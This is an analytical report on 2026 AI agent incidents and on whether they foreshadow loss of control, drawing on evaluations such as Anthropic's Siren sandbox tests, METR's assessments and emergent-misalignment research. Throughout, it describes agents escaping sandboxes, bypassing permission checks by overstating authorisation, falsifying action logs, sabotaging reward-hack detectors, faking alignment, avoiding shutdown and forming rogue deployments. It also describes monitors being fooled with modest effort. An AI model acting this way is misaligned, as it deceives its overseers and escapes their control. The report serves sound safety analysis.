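AI developers can divide incidents by the number of runs they examined, but the rate depends heavily on which runs they include. Anthropic's July review found six runs in which a model attacked outside systems, out of about 141,000, or one in 23,500. After its wider search, the total was seven runs out of 481 million, or one in 69 million. The lower rate doesn't show that the models had become safer, because the second collection included vast numbers of transcripts from work that gave a model no chance to attack outside systems.

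Anthropic also reports a rate from its own staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, monitoring caught the model getting round safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, the model started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Together, these behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, a completion being a single output from the model. A long job can involve hundreds of outputs. If a job takes 500, and the bad ones are scattered at random, a rate of 0.01% would affect about one job in 20. The true share of jobs could be much lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit and several bad outputs may come from the same job. It could also be higher, because monitoring may miss some bad outputs.

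Detection of incidents and models' opportunities to cause them have both changed over the period that people want to compare. Anthropic disclosed its four break-ins within six weeks of one another because it had only just started looking for them. It has also been running more hacking tests, which gives its models more opportunities to misbehave. It began in February 2025 with a single set of 40 exercises and has added others since.

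Agents may now have fewer opportunities to break into outside systems during tests. Under rules that Anthropic published in August, hacking tests run without internet access by default, and someone must verify the isolation before each test begins. If there are fewer break-ins next year, that will be good evidence that the isolation works but very weak evidence that the models behave better.

### METR's catalogue

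Another collection, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, focuses on severity. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from staying within the bounds of the task to resisting an active investigation or an attempt to shut the agent down.

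Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. It says some cases came close to what agents would need to start a minimal rogue deployment, though not one that could survive a determined effort to shut it down.

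The catalogue cannot show whether such cases are becoming more common, because of how METR chose them. It took 18 from its own tests, picking those that seemed most interesting from more than 100 successful cheats. It took 21 from documents that Anthropic publishes about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies supplied the other two anonymously. Nearly half the cases therefore come from Anthropic's publications, and a developer that published nothing would have no entries unless METR had caught its models cheating. METR accepts that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

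METR's catalogue of incidents, first compiled for a report on February and March 2026, provides a rough baseline for severity. In July, some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of the record of their actions, which is closer to erasing evidence than anything METR had catalogued in the spring.

### Rates from tests

Testers choose how many times to run a model, so their results come with a denominator. Four sets of tests bear on the trend.

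After the summer's incidents, Anthropic simulated the exercise in which Mythos 5 had published malicious software, but this time the task could be solved only by going outside its stated limits. Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5 and two newer models were willing to take a severely harmful action.

Anthropic's Siren evaluation, published on 24 November, uses much more ordinary tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) describes more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 sandboxes, each with a deliberate and easily found weakness. The agent gets a routine system administration job, which is sometimes impossible to finish from inside the sandbox. Something useful, such as a credential or an important file, is outside. The instructions may urge the agent to be thorough or to hurry, but they never permit it to leave. Exame (2026) reports that Anthropic tested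 six models without the safeguards in customers' versions.

UK AISI tested whether several Claude models would continue a sabotage attempt. It warns that its methods are still in development and cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

Outside researchers Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also tested models from four companies in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They started from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its user's instructions (a separate collection from METR's 44). They turned these into tasks and wrote variations on them, 286 in all, in fields such as office work, travel and healthcare. In one, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent can also post from the user's account, but nobody has authorised it to. In every task, a simulated user answers any questions the agent asks, and the agent can finish without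 overstepping. The researchers ran every task on the models under a range of settings, for a total of 6,864 runs.

| Test | What counts as misbehaviour | Models | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise | Severely harmful action | Claude Mythos 5 | About 80% |
| | | Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 | About 30% |
| Siren | Misuse that no reasonable reading of the task allows | Mythos 5 | 25.8% |
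| | | Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% |
| | | Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models | 0.6–1.6% |
| UK AISI's sabotage test | Actively continuing the sabotage | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| | | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| | | Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| | | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | A listed action outside the user's authority | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 | 19.2% overall; 10.5–26.6% by configuration |

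### Why the rates differ

The fall in Anthropic's two tests starts from Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as an outlier, the most willing of the models it tested to leave its sandbox or act against outsiders. A series that begins with an unusually bad result is likely to show improvement afterwards. AISI's figures, which cover earlier models, do not move steadily in either direction. Anthropic's results also do not show how other companies' models have changed, which may be different.

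The choice of what to count matters even more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that recent models looked outside the sandbox, or reached for something there, in 21–32% of Siren's scenarios. In those scenarios, the models misused what they found at most 1.6% of the time. A journalist could accurately report either that Claude tries to leave its sandbox in about a quarter of scenarios or that it almost never does anything seriously wrong.

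This also explains much of the apparent conflict with the 19.2% that Zhang and colleagues found. They deliberately set a low threshold. If a user asks which emails to delete and the agent deletes a few worthless promotions itself, they count it, because the decision was the user's. Siren's figure for misuse would exclude many such cases. Zhang and colleagues also tested none of the newest Claude models, and they tested each model at only one point in time, so their figure can't show a trend.

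The claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them goes too far. Every task was based on a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and each includes some pressure to do so again. A random sample of office work would presumably contain many more tasks without that pressure. But the figure could be too low for the tasks tested, because the researchers counted only actions they had listed in advance. The runs were also short, with a five-minute deadline.

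The agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy, and in 20.8% of closely matched runs when it wouldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment gives little sign that agents restrain themselves when much is at stake, at least when the stakes are simulated. If they did, a high rate of trivial oversteps would be fairly harmless.

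Telling the models to reason for longer made no overall difference either, and configurations that completed more tasks were no better or worse at staying within their authority. Making models more capable in general may therefore do little to reduce overstepping unless developers also train them to avoid it.

### Better behaviour, practice or recognition?

The newest models may have improved so much in Siren because they learned to respect limits, were trained on tasks very like the test, or recognised the test and behaved accordingly.

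ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic has trained its newer models not to cross boundaries, both through examples of good behaviour and in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Oscar O'Rahilly, who co-led the work on Siren, said this could be a main reason for the improvement. But according to Infobae, Anthropic says the training is not enough to explain the result for Mythos 5.2.

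If the training had taught the models only to pass tests of this kind, the improvement should disappear in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic's experiments on the older Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 provide some evidence against this. Training on Anthropic's written principles, on examples of good answers to hard questions and on varied practice tasks each reduced misbehaviour in traps unlike the training material. The models could not have read about the trap scenario, because Anthropic collected their initial training data before it published the scenario. But these were different models facing different traps, so the results show only that this sort of training can carry over to new situations, not how far it did so in Siren.

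Test recognition is harder to rule out as a reason for the newer models' better behaviour. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the four newest models mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test in 43–67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. Anthropic does not know whether this suspicion made them more careful.

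Caution during suspected tests cannot account for most of the fall. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned a test in 67% of scenarios, more often than any other model. Even if it misused something in 1.6% of all scenarios, the top of the reported range, and every case came from the 33% in which it mentioned no test, its rate in those scenarios would be only about 5%. Mythos 5 had a rate of 25.8% across all scenarios, and if suspicion made it more careful, its rate when it suspected nothing must have been even higher.

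Suspicion might also make models less careful. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. According to iXBT, a Russian technology site, O'Rahilly said that other experiments suggested Claude may respect limits better when it believes a situation is real. If so, the growing suspicion should have raised the rates in Siren, but they fell.

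Test recognition could still explain the fall if suspecting a test made the older models reckless but makes the newer ones careful, or if the newer models often recognise a test without writing it down. Neither seems the most natural explanation. The newest Claude models have probably become better at leaving alone what they find outside a sandbox, though nobody knows how much better they are when they aren't being tested.

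All six models left the sandbox 68–96% less often when Anthropic added a description of it and six rules to their instructions. One rule was to stop and report when a task needed access that the agent lacked. Clubic reports that the newest models then left the sandbox in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter. Much of the newest models' remaining overstepping therefore seems to depend on unclear limits, but Mythos 5 often overstepped even when the limits were clear.

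A model can also do well on known tests and still have a serious fault that none of them covers. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and only slightly worse than that of Mythos Preview. But Anthropic's tests had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and that couldn't be solved within the permitted limits. Only tests built after the incidents showed how far Mythos 5 stood out. Siren now fills part of that gap, but a future model could do well on it and still fail in a situation that nobody has thought to test.

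### Fewer failures, more harm

The worst known incidents have become more serious. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe most of the harm in their sample, which ends in March, as limited, minor or easy to reverse. In one of the exceptions, a coding agent deleted a live system holding two and a half years of students' work. In July, hundreds of agents worked together to attack another company.

That doesn't show that a typical incident does more harm than before. When more incidents happen, the worst of them is likely to be worse, even if nothing else has changed. If one incident in 1,000 is as serious as the Hugging Face attack, 100 incidents a year will include such an attack about once a decade, and 1,000 a year will include one about every year. The settings also differ, since the X posts came mostly from people using agents for ordinary work, while OpenAI's agents were running a hacking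 test without the usual safeguards. A fair comparison of severity would need incidents from the same setting at different times, and the public record has too few of those.

People may expose more to AI because it behaves better. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, explains why Anthropic considered that model both its best aligned yet and its greatest alignment risk. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, and its methods are harder for people to follow. People also have good reason to supervise it less, because it gets more done when they leave it alone. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, similarly complained to Common Dreams that exaggerated marketing leads people to use AI for riskier and riskier purposes.

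The total damage from incidents can rise even as the incident rate falls. Suppose that last year's agents did a million jobs, overstepped in one of every 1,000 and caused an average of £100 of damage each time, for a total of £100,000. This year's agents overstep in only one of every 5,000 jobs, but they do ten million jobs, and their wider access raises the average damage to £500 per incident. The total is now £1 million, ten times as much as last year, although someone who looked only at the rate would report that the agents had become five times safer.

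The rate would have had to fall fifty-fold to keep the total at £100,000. The fall in Siren from Mythos 5 to the newest models was between 16-fold and 43-fold. Even if all of it carried over to real use, it would not offset that much growth in exposure and severity.

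## Would the same behaviour persist and do more harm in more capable systems?

With more jobs and wider access, agents can do more damage even if they become no more capable. People who regard the incidents of 2026 as precursors expect agents to become more capable too. They reason that developers will train future agents much as they train today's, by rewarding them for finishing tasks, and that agents trained this way pick up habits that help them finish, including some that nobody wants. If those habits persist when agents are much better at hacking, hiding and planning, an agent could cause a disaster for the same reason that another caused an outage in 2026. For example, if the bookkeeper's agent pays invoices because it was always rewarded for settling them, a more capable version might find another login when its own is cancelled.

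In *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Raj reports a version of this argument from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Christiano warned that reinforcement learning could give agents an incentive to undermine human control, seek power and resources, and hide what they are doing. He said recent incidents suggest that these risks are no longer just theoretical.

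The conclusion depends on all of the premises. Suppose someone gives an 80% probability to each of four premises, assuming each time that the earlier ones hold: future training will resemble today's, such training rewards bad ways of finishing tasks, the resulting habits persist, and growing capability makes them dangerous. The probability that all four hold is then about 41%. That is still very high for a potential catastrophe, but it is low enough compared with 80% to show why each premise needs its own evidence.

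### What the training rewards

Much recent progress in AI comes from training models on tasks whose answers a computer program can check. The developer lets the model attempt a task hundreds of times and reinforces whatever it did in the attempts that passed. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* points out that the program checks only the result. Cheating to get the right answer is therefore reinforced as much as doing the work.

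How much cheating a model learns this way depends on how hard its tasks are. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at an easy task, succeeding honestly in 600 and by cheating in ten. Fewer than 2% of the rewarded attempts involve cheating. On a hard task, the model might succeed honestly only ten times and by cheating ten times, so half of the rewarded attempts involve cheating. On an impossible task, all of them do. As models master the easy tasks, developers have to train them on harder ones, so the problem could grow with capability unless the checks improve too.

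Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for a single cause and did not find one, so the newspaper goes beyond the evidence in blaming this one change in training for both of the summer's best-known escapes. But the fault is common enough to suggest some shared cause. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises its work from March to June, concludes that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish, or appear to finish, them.

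Developers can keep the training method but check how a model reached its answer, remove impossible tasks, or reward the model for admitting that it is stuck. They may also replace the method altogether. According to Raj, Christiano thinks fully automated AI research could produce more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. If so, the systems he fears most might come from methods nobody has thought of yet. That wouldn't make them any safer, but the incidents of 2026 would be weaker evidence about them, and the case for worry would depend more on general arguments about powerful agents.

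### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

An agent that has learned to cheat only on programming exercises is a nuisance. The precursor argument depends on the cheating carrying over to other situations, and researchers have found that bad behaviour can spread surprisingly widely.

Early in 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues described what they called emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. Afterwards the model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. When the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the wider misbehaviour did not appear, although the code was the same. The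 model seems to have learned from what the code implied about the assistant's intentions.

Their paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2026 with results for a later model, GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers in up to half of cases. The increase is worrying for anyone who hopes that more capable models will resist the effect, though two models from one company are too few to establish a trend. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment in several model families, including very small models, and with other training material, such as bad medical advice.

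In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues studied behaviour more like that in the incidents. They trained GPT-4.1 on about a thousand examples of harmless reward hacking, in tasks such as writing poems and simple functions. The model then hacked in new settings and also showed unrelated misbehaviour, including attempts to avoid being shut down.

In all these experiments the model imitated examples that researchers had written for it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the same thing could happen when a model learns to cheat because training rewards it. They gave a model information about ways to cheat at programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because a model could cheat at them.

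The model's results got worse on every test of misalignment at about the point in training when it learned to cheat, though nobody had trained it to do anything the tests measured. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked what its goals were, its reasoning showed that it was pretending to share its developers' aims in about half of its answers.

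Safety training then fixed only part of the problem. Because the training prompts resembled ordinary chats, the model behaved well in chats but remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent. This is probably the most relevant result for the incidents of 2026, because it shows how a model can pass the checks developers run most often and still misbehave when given tools and a long task.

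Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked much better. It reduced the wider misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated in almost every task. As with the security class, a model trained to break rules with permission seems much less likely to start breaking them elsewhere than one trained to break them without permission.

That complicates a warning from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that a very capable agent trained and told to carry out "nefarious acts" will probably go beyond its operator's intent and do worse things (quoted in Business Today, 2026). This is his judgement, not an experimental result. Betley's and MacDiarmid's results suggest that the danger depends on whether the model learns to see the acts as permitted. A clearly authorised hacking exercise may therefore be fairly safe in this respect, but one in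 which the agent regularly gets away with breaking the stated rules may not be.

The damage can also be easy to undo. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI restored good behaviour in models with emergent misalignment by training them on only a few hundred harmless examples. However, the researchers had caused the problem themselves and knew what to look for. Anthropic released Mythos 5 without knowing how recklessly it behaved in a hacking exercise, so the company had no reason to correct that behaviour.

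None of these experiments tracked a behaviour from one generation of models to the next. A company trains each new model with some of the same tasks and methods and some different ones, so the model doesn't simply inherit its predecessor's behaviour. Mythos 5 was more reckless than the models before and after it, which suggests that a company's choices about each model matter a great deal. The experiments do make it plausible that if a company keeps rewarding cheating, its next model will learn other bad behaviour as well.

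### Combining the signs

A tendency to misbehave is only one factor in a serious loss of control. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (November 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues proposed a way to combine several factors into one number. They borrowed the idea from theories of crime, which explain harmful conduct as a combination of motive, ability and weak control. They divided these three factors into 13 aspects and scored them using 29 sets of tests.

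| Factor | Aspects tested | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety) | Favouring AI and sycophancy were often around 0.5 or higher; curiosity was generally lower |
| Harm-enabling capability | Acting autonomously, hacking, knowledge relevant to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Weapons knowledge varied little, from 0.58 to 0.74; autonomy and hacking varied much more |
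| Monitoring evasion | Awareness of the situation, hiding abilities, deception, persuasion, sabotage of controls | Awareness averaged 0.71, hiding abilities 0.18 and sabotage 0.21 |

The overall score is the product of the three:

loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

A model with 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.4 for evasion would score about 0.10. If its evasion fell to zero, so would its overall score, however capable it was. An average could make a very capable but well-behaved model look dangerous. Multiplication is reasonable if a serious loss of control requires all three factors, though Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out finer interactions between them.

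To check the score, the researchers designed 20 risky scenarios, each with 20 versions, and ran all 400 cases on 13 models. In one scenario, an agent short of memory on a shared machine could shut down a competitor's process and describe this as routine maintenance. In another, agents could work together to bypass a restriction that none of them could easily bypass alone. The researchers counted a case as a failure only if the agent achieved the harmful objective and another AI model reviewing the record afterwards didn't notice.

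Across the 13 models, the correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 means that all the points lie on a rising straight line. Across individual scenarios as well as models, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for only about a third of the variation. The score is therefore better at ranking models than at predicting what a given model will do in a given situation.

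The figure of 0.84 is also imprecise. Even if all 13 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.95. Five of them were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so the sample provides less independent evidence than 13 unrelated models would.

Using the score to predict a real loss of control faces bigger obstacles. Nobody has observed such an event, so no one can say what probability a score of 0.10 or 0.17 corresponds to. Huang and colleagues also built each scenario by combining one aspect from each factor, so the outcome they predicted was made from the same aspects as their prediction. This is a bit like showing that short driving tests predict crashes in a simulator. The result is useful if the simulator resembles a real road, but the correlation can't show that it does.

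Some of the scenarios also told the agent to misbehave. In one published example, the instructions order it to keep a hidden copy of malicious software that it is supposed to destroy. Misbehaviour in such a case is better evidence of obedience to a harmful order than of what the agent would do without one. Several of the agents of 2026, by contrast, broke their orders. A monitor's failure to notice bad behaviour in a finished record also does not show that people would be unable to stop an agent they had noticed.

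Simulations may become less informative as models improve. METR's *Notes* (2026) describes a 16 November comparison of 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests. Recent models are increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often because an environment looks fake or a temptation looks like a trap. This makes a low score harder to trust.

Even so, the study adds to the precursor argument by suggesting that developers could check whether the same model is strong on all three factors. Most incidents involve one or two, and people tend to argue about each incident as if it had to prove the whole argument. The highest overall score among the 13 models was 0.17, which Huang and colleagues regard as below the level that might enable loss of control. None of the 13 was among the models responsible for the summer's main incidents.

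### The means to keep going

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had considered a similar combination at real companies. METR asked whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unedited chains of thought, and to private information about how they used and monitored the models.

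It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. They couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

On software projects where progress is easy to check, agents could complete work that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's moves, which matter more when people are trying to find the system. METR found that agents misbehaved to finish their tasks, and it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

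As for opportunity, one of METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. However, the researcher could plan in private, and Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost at once if it had also been monitoring the researcher's notes. The most advanced models had to reason in words to do hard tasks, so METR thought monitoring their reasoning would probably work. The safety margin in spring 2026 therefore depended partly on models continuing to think in a form people could read.

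METR had better access than most outside assessors, but on terms that favoured the companies. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information, and all of them could remove private details. METR stands by its findings but admits that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

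It also predicted that plausible rogue deployments would become substantially more robust in the coming months. The Hugging Face attack came about four months after the assessment ended and fits part of that prediction, since many agents kept going for days before anyone stopped them. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the attack, compared it with incidents from six months earlier and wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports.

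Her phrase conveys how much had changed in half a year, but there is no agreed scale for measuring halfway, and the remaining part may be harder. OpenAI had launched these agents itself, on its own computers, so they didn't have to find money or machines to run on. They also didn't have to survive a determined attempt to shut them down, which METR judged in the spring to be beyond agents' ability. The attack is good evidence that agents can reach a dangerous scale before people notice, but much weaker evidence that they could avoid being shut down afterwards.

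### Less time after a warning

People may have less time than they thought to learn from small incidents before AI systems gain the missing abilities, according to evidence METR published on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's investigation, which lasted from 12 August to 29 October and drew on private data and interviews with staff. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to three times.

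The best single measurement of how fast AI is improving is Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express, it has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though it considers that figure very uncertain. People are still in charge of the research, and AI mostly assists them.

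If agents able to keep a rogue deployment going were two years away at the old pace, they would be one year away at twice the pace, and between eight and about 18 months away across METR's range. Late detection also becomes more dangerous. Anthropic took about seven months to find the break-in of January 2026. At double speed, models improve as much in seven months as they used to in 14, so a company could discover a warning about one model when it was already using a far more capable one. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish writes that the pace of progress determines how quickly the risks increase.

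These calculations assume that stealth and strategy improve as fast as the abilities in the index, which may be wrong. Infobae reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR had found agents weakest at skills that are hard to check. It also thinks progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. But further automation of research could speed up progress again. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident because its understanding changed several times during the investigation.

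Outsiders have little evidence to check the finding against. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and McCandlish explained that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. Part of the acceleration also appears only in models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump with the Mythos models and no lasting change in pace. The research group Epoch AI provides some independent support in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, but attributed this to models trained to reason at length rather than to the automation of research.

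METR's polls of Anthropic's staff deserve much less weight. In October, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these quick answers as very weak evidence, and an individual who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

### Could alignment improve faster than capability?

More capable systems would be less worrying if alignment improved faster than capability. Huang and colleagues found some support for this hope, because risk did not simply rise with capability. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often in the scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at recognising its situation but seldom used this to evade control. The researchers suggest that alignment work may explain much of the difference. Anthropic's newest models have improved on the company's own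 tests, which also supports this hope.

OpenAI also claims progress. It described GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as its most aligned model so far, and Pachocki reported significant results from two kinds of training. The Indian Express's *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay* explains his distinction between goal alignment (whether a model sticks to the objectives it is given) and value alignment (whether it can apply principles in new situations). Pachocki considers value alignment much harder. As machines become more capable, they work in settings less like those they were trained in, and people can't easily be sure how they will act there. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

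The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss a more general version of the same hope, the "alignment survival story", in which AI becomes extremely powerful but humanity survives because people succeed in aligning it. They doubt it, arguing that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones, that instrumental convergence will push them towards power and self-preservation, and that alignment techniques have an uninspiring record so far. Only the third reason is mainly a claim about evidence, and recent tests have weakened it, at least for models in familiar situations.

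Because the risk score is calculated by multiplication, if a model's capability rises from 0.4 to 0.8, its score for misaligned motives must halve to keep the overall risk the same, assuming its ability to evade monitoring doesn't change. But a more capable model may also be better at deception, in which case the motive score would have to fall further. Motive may also depend on capability. In three Qwen models, switching on extended reasoning raised the average score for misaligned motives by 18–33%.

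Huang and colleagues also tried to make one model, Qwen3.5-27B, safer by training it to correct its worst tendencies. Its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%, and to 22% with a monitor tailored to its particular weaknesses. The model's general abilities hardly suffered, but more than two thirds of the failures remained.

Better alignment on average may not be enough, because a single unusually reckless model, such as Mythos 5, can cause much of the trouble. Alignment would have to keep ahead of capability in every powerful model a company runs, including research models that customers never see.

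### Accidents or consistent pursuit?

A very different reason for doubting the precursor argument is that agents may not be consistent enough to carry a bad aim through to the end. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail because they steadily pursue the wrong thing or because their behaviour is erratic. They split each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

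Suppose two agents should each pay a supplier £100. The first pays £120 every time. The second pays £80 half the time and £120 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 400. The first agent's error comes entirely from bias, because it makes the same mistake every time. The second agent's error comes entirely from variance, because its payments average £100 but each one is off by £20. The researchers define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, which is zero for the first agent and one for the second.

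They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on programming tasks and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety. They usually asked each question at least 30 times. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their errors became. Question difficulty explains only part of this, because incoherence was also higher in longer attempts at the same question.

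On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors tended to be less coherent, though this result was noisy. Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI may misbehave unpredictably and cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

If that holds, the worst scenarios are less likely, because a system that wants to escape human control for good would have to pursue that aim through thousands of steps. Some of the evidence from 2026 fits this, since Mythos 5 went ahead with its upload in fewer than half of Anthropic's replays. But Claude Opus 4.7 made the same mistake in all four of its runs, which looks much more like bias.

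The study measures whether a model gets the right answer, whereas many of the agents in the incidents achieved their goals by unauthorised means. An agent can use erratic methods while consistently pursuing a passing score. The researchers conclude that work on reward hacking and badly specified goals becomes relatively more important, so their result is not a reason to dismiss the incidents.

Groups of agents may also make up for the inconsistency of their members. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent's discovery stayed on the message board for others to use after that agent lost its way or ran out of time. Among a thousand erratic agents, a few will stumble on something that works, and the rest can copy it. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers from a model reduced incoherence, but they did not test large groups of agents sharing their work, and the models they used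 date from 2025.

### What could a rogue system make people do?

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July 2026, accepts most of the precursor argument but expects a much less dramatic outcome. In a post quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI*, he wrote that he wouldn't be terribly surprised if some rogue AIs already existed, but that they would probably be bad at what they do and wouldn't last long without human help. He expects there to be many in a few years, and he thinks a strategy that relies purely on containment or alignment won't work.

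However, he doubts that the result will be nearly as catastrophic as people predict. He writes that loss of control is "not a binary, it's a matter of degree", and asks what coercive power rogue AIs would have. Forbes BiH's *Bivši futurista OpenAI-ja upozorava na AI sisteme* adds that he expects rogue AIs to compete for resources with other AI systems that are better aligned with people. He does not think humanity is doomed, but wants it to prepare.

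Apollo Research's bands also treat loss of control as a matter of degree. Achiam's question distinguishes being outside human control from having power over people, two things the phrase "rogue AI" conflates. A system that rents a server with stolen money and keeps itself running is outside human control, but it may have no more power over anyone than an ordinary criminal has. To threaten a society, it would need to control something people can't do without, or be able to do harm they can't prevent.

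The blog's author replies that modern societies run on software, so agents could gain coercive power by taking over payment systems, electricity grids or air traffic control. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports a claim by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

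An agent that breaks into a system may not be able to keep control of it, though. Hugging Face shut the agents out once it had found them, and replaced the credentials they had taken. The operator of an electricity grid could do the same, or switch to manual control, but perhaps only after a long and dangerous interruption. An agent wouldn't have to control the grid for long to kill people. Achiam's argument is therefore more convincing about permanent rule by machines than about large, temporary disasters, which Apollo Research would class as bounded loss of control.

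The shared-cause argument weakens his hope that aligned systems will keep rogue ones in check. If the defending systems were trained the same way as the rogue ones, they may have the same faults, and a situation that makes one misbehave could affect many at once. In July, most of the OpenAI agents on the message board joined the attack. This is an extreme case, because nearly all of them ran on one model. A defence that used models from several companies, trained in different ways, would have a better chance.

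## Could the most dangerous systems give no warning?

All the evidence so far comes from agents that somebody eventually caught. A system that wanted to escape human control, and knew that people retrain or shut down misbehaving systems, would have a reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. If the most dangerous systems behave this way, the incidents of 2026 are a poor guide to them, and a year without incidents would be no better a guide.

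### Good behaviour as a strategy

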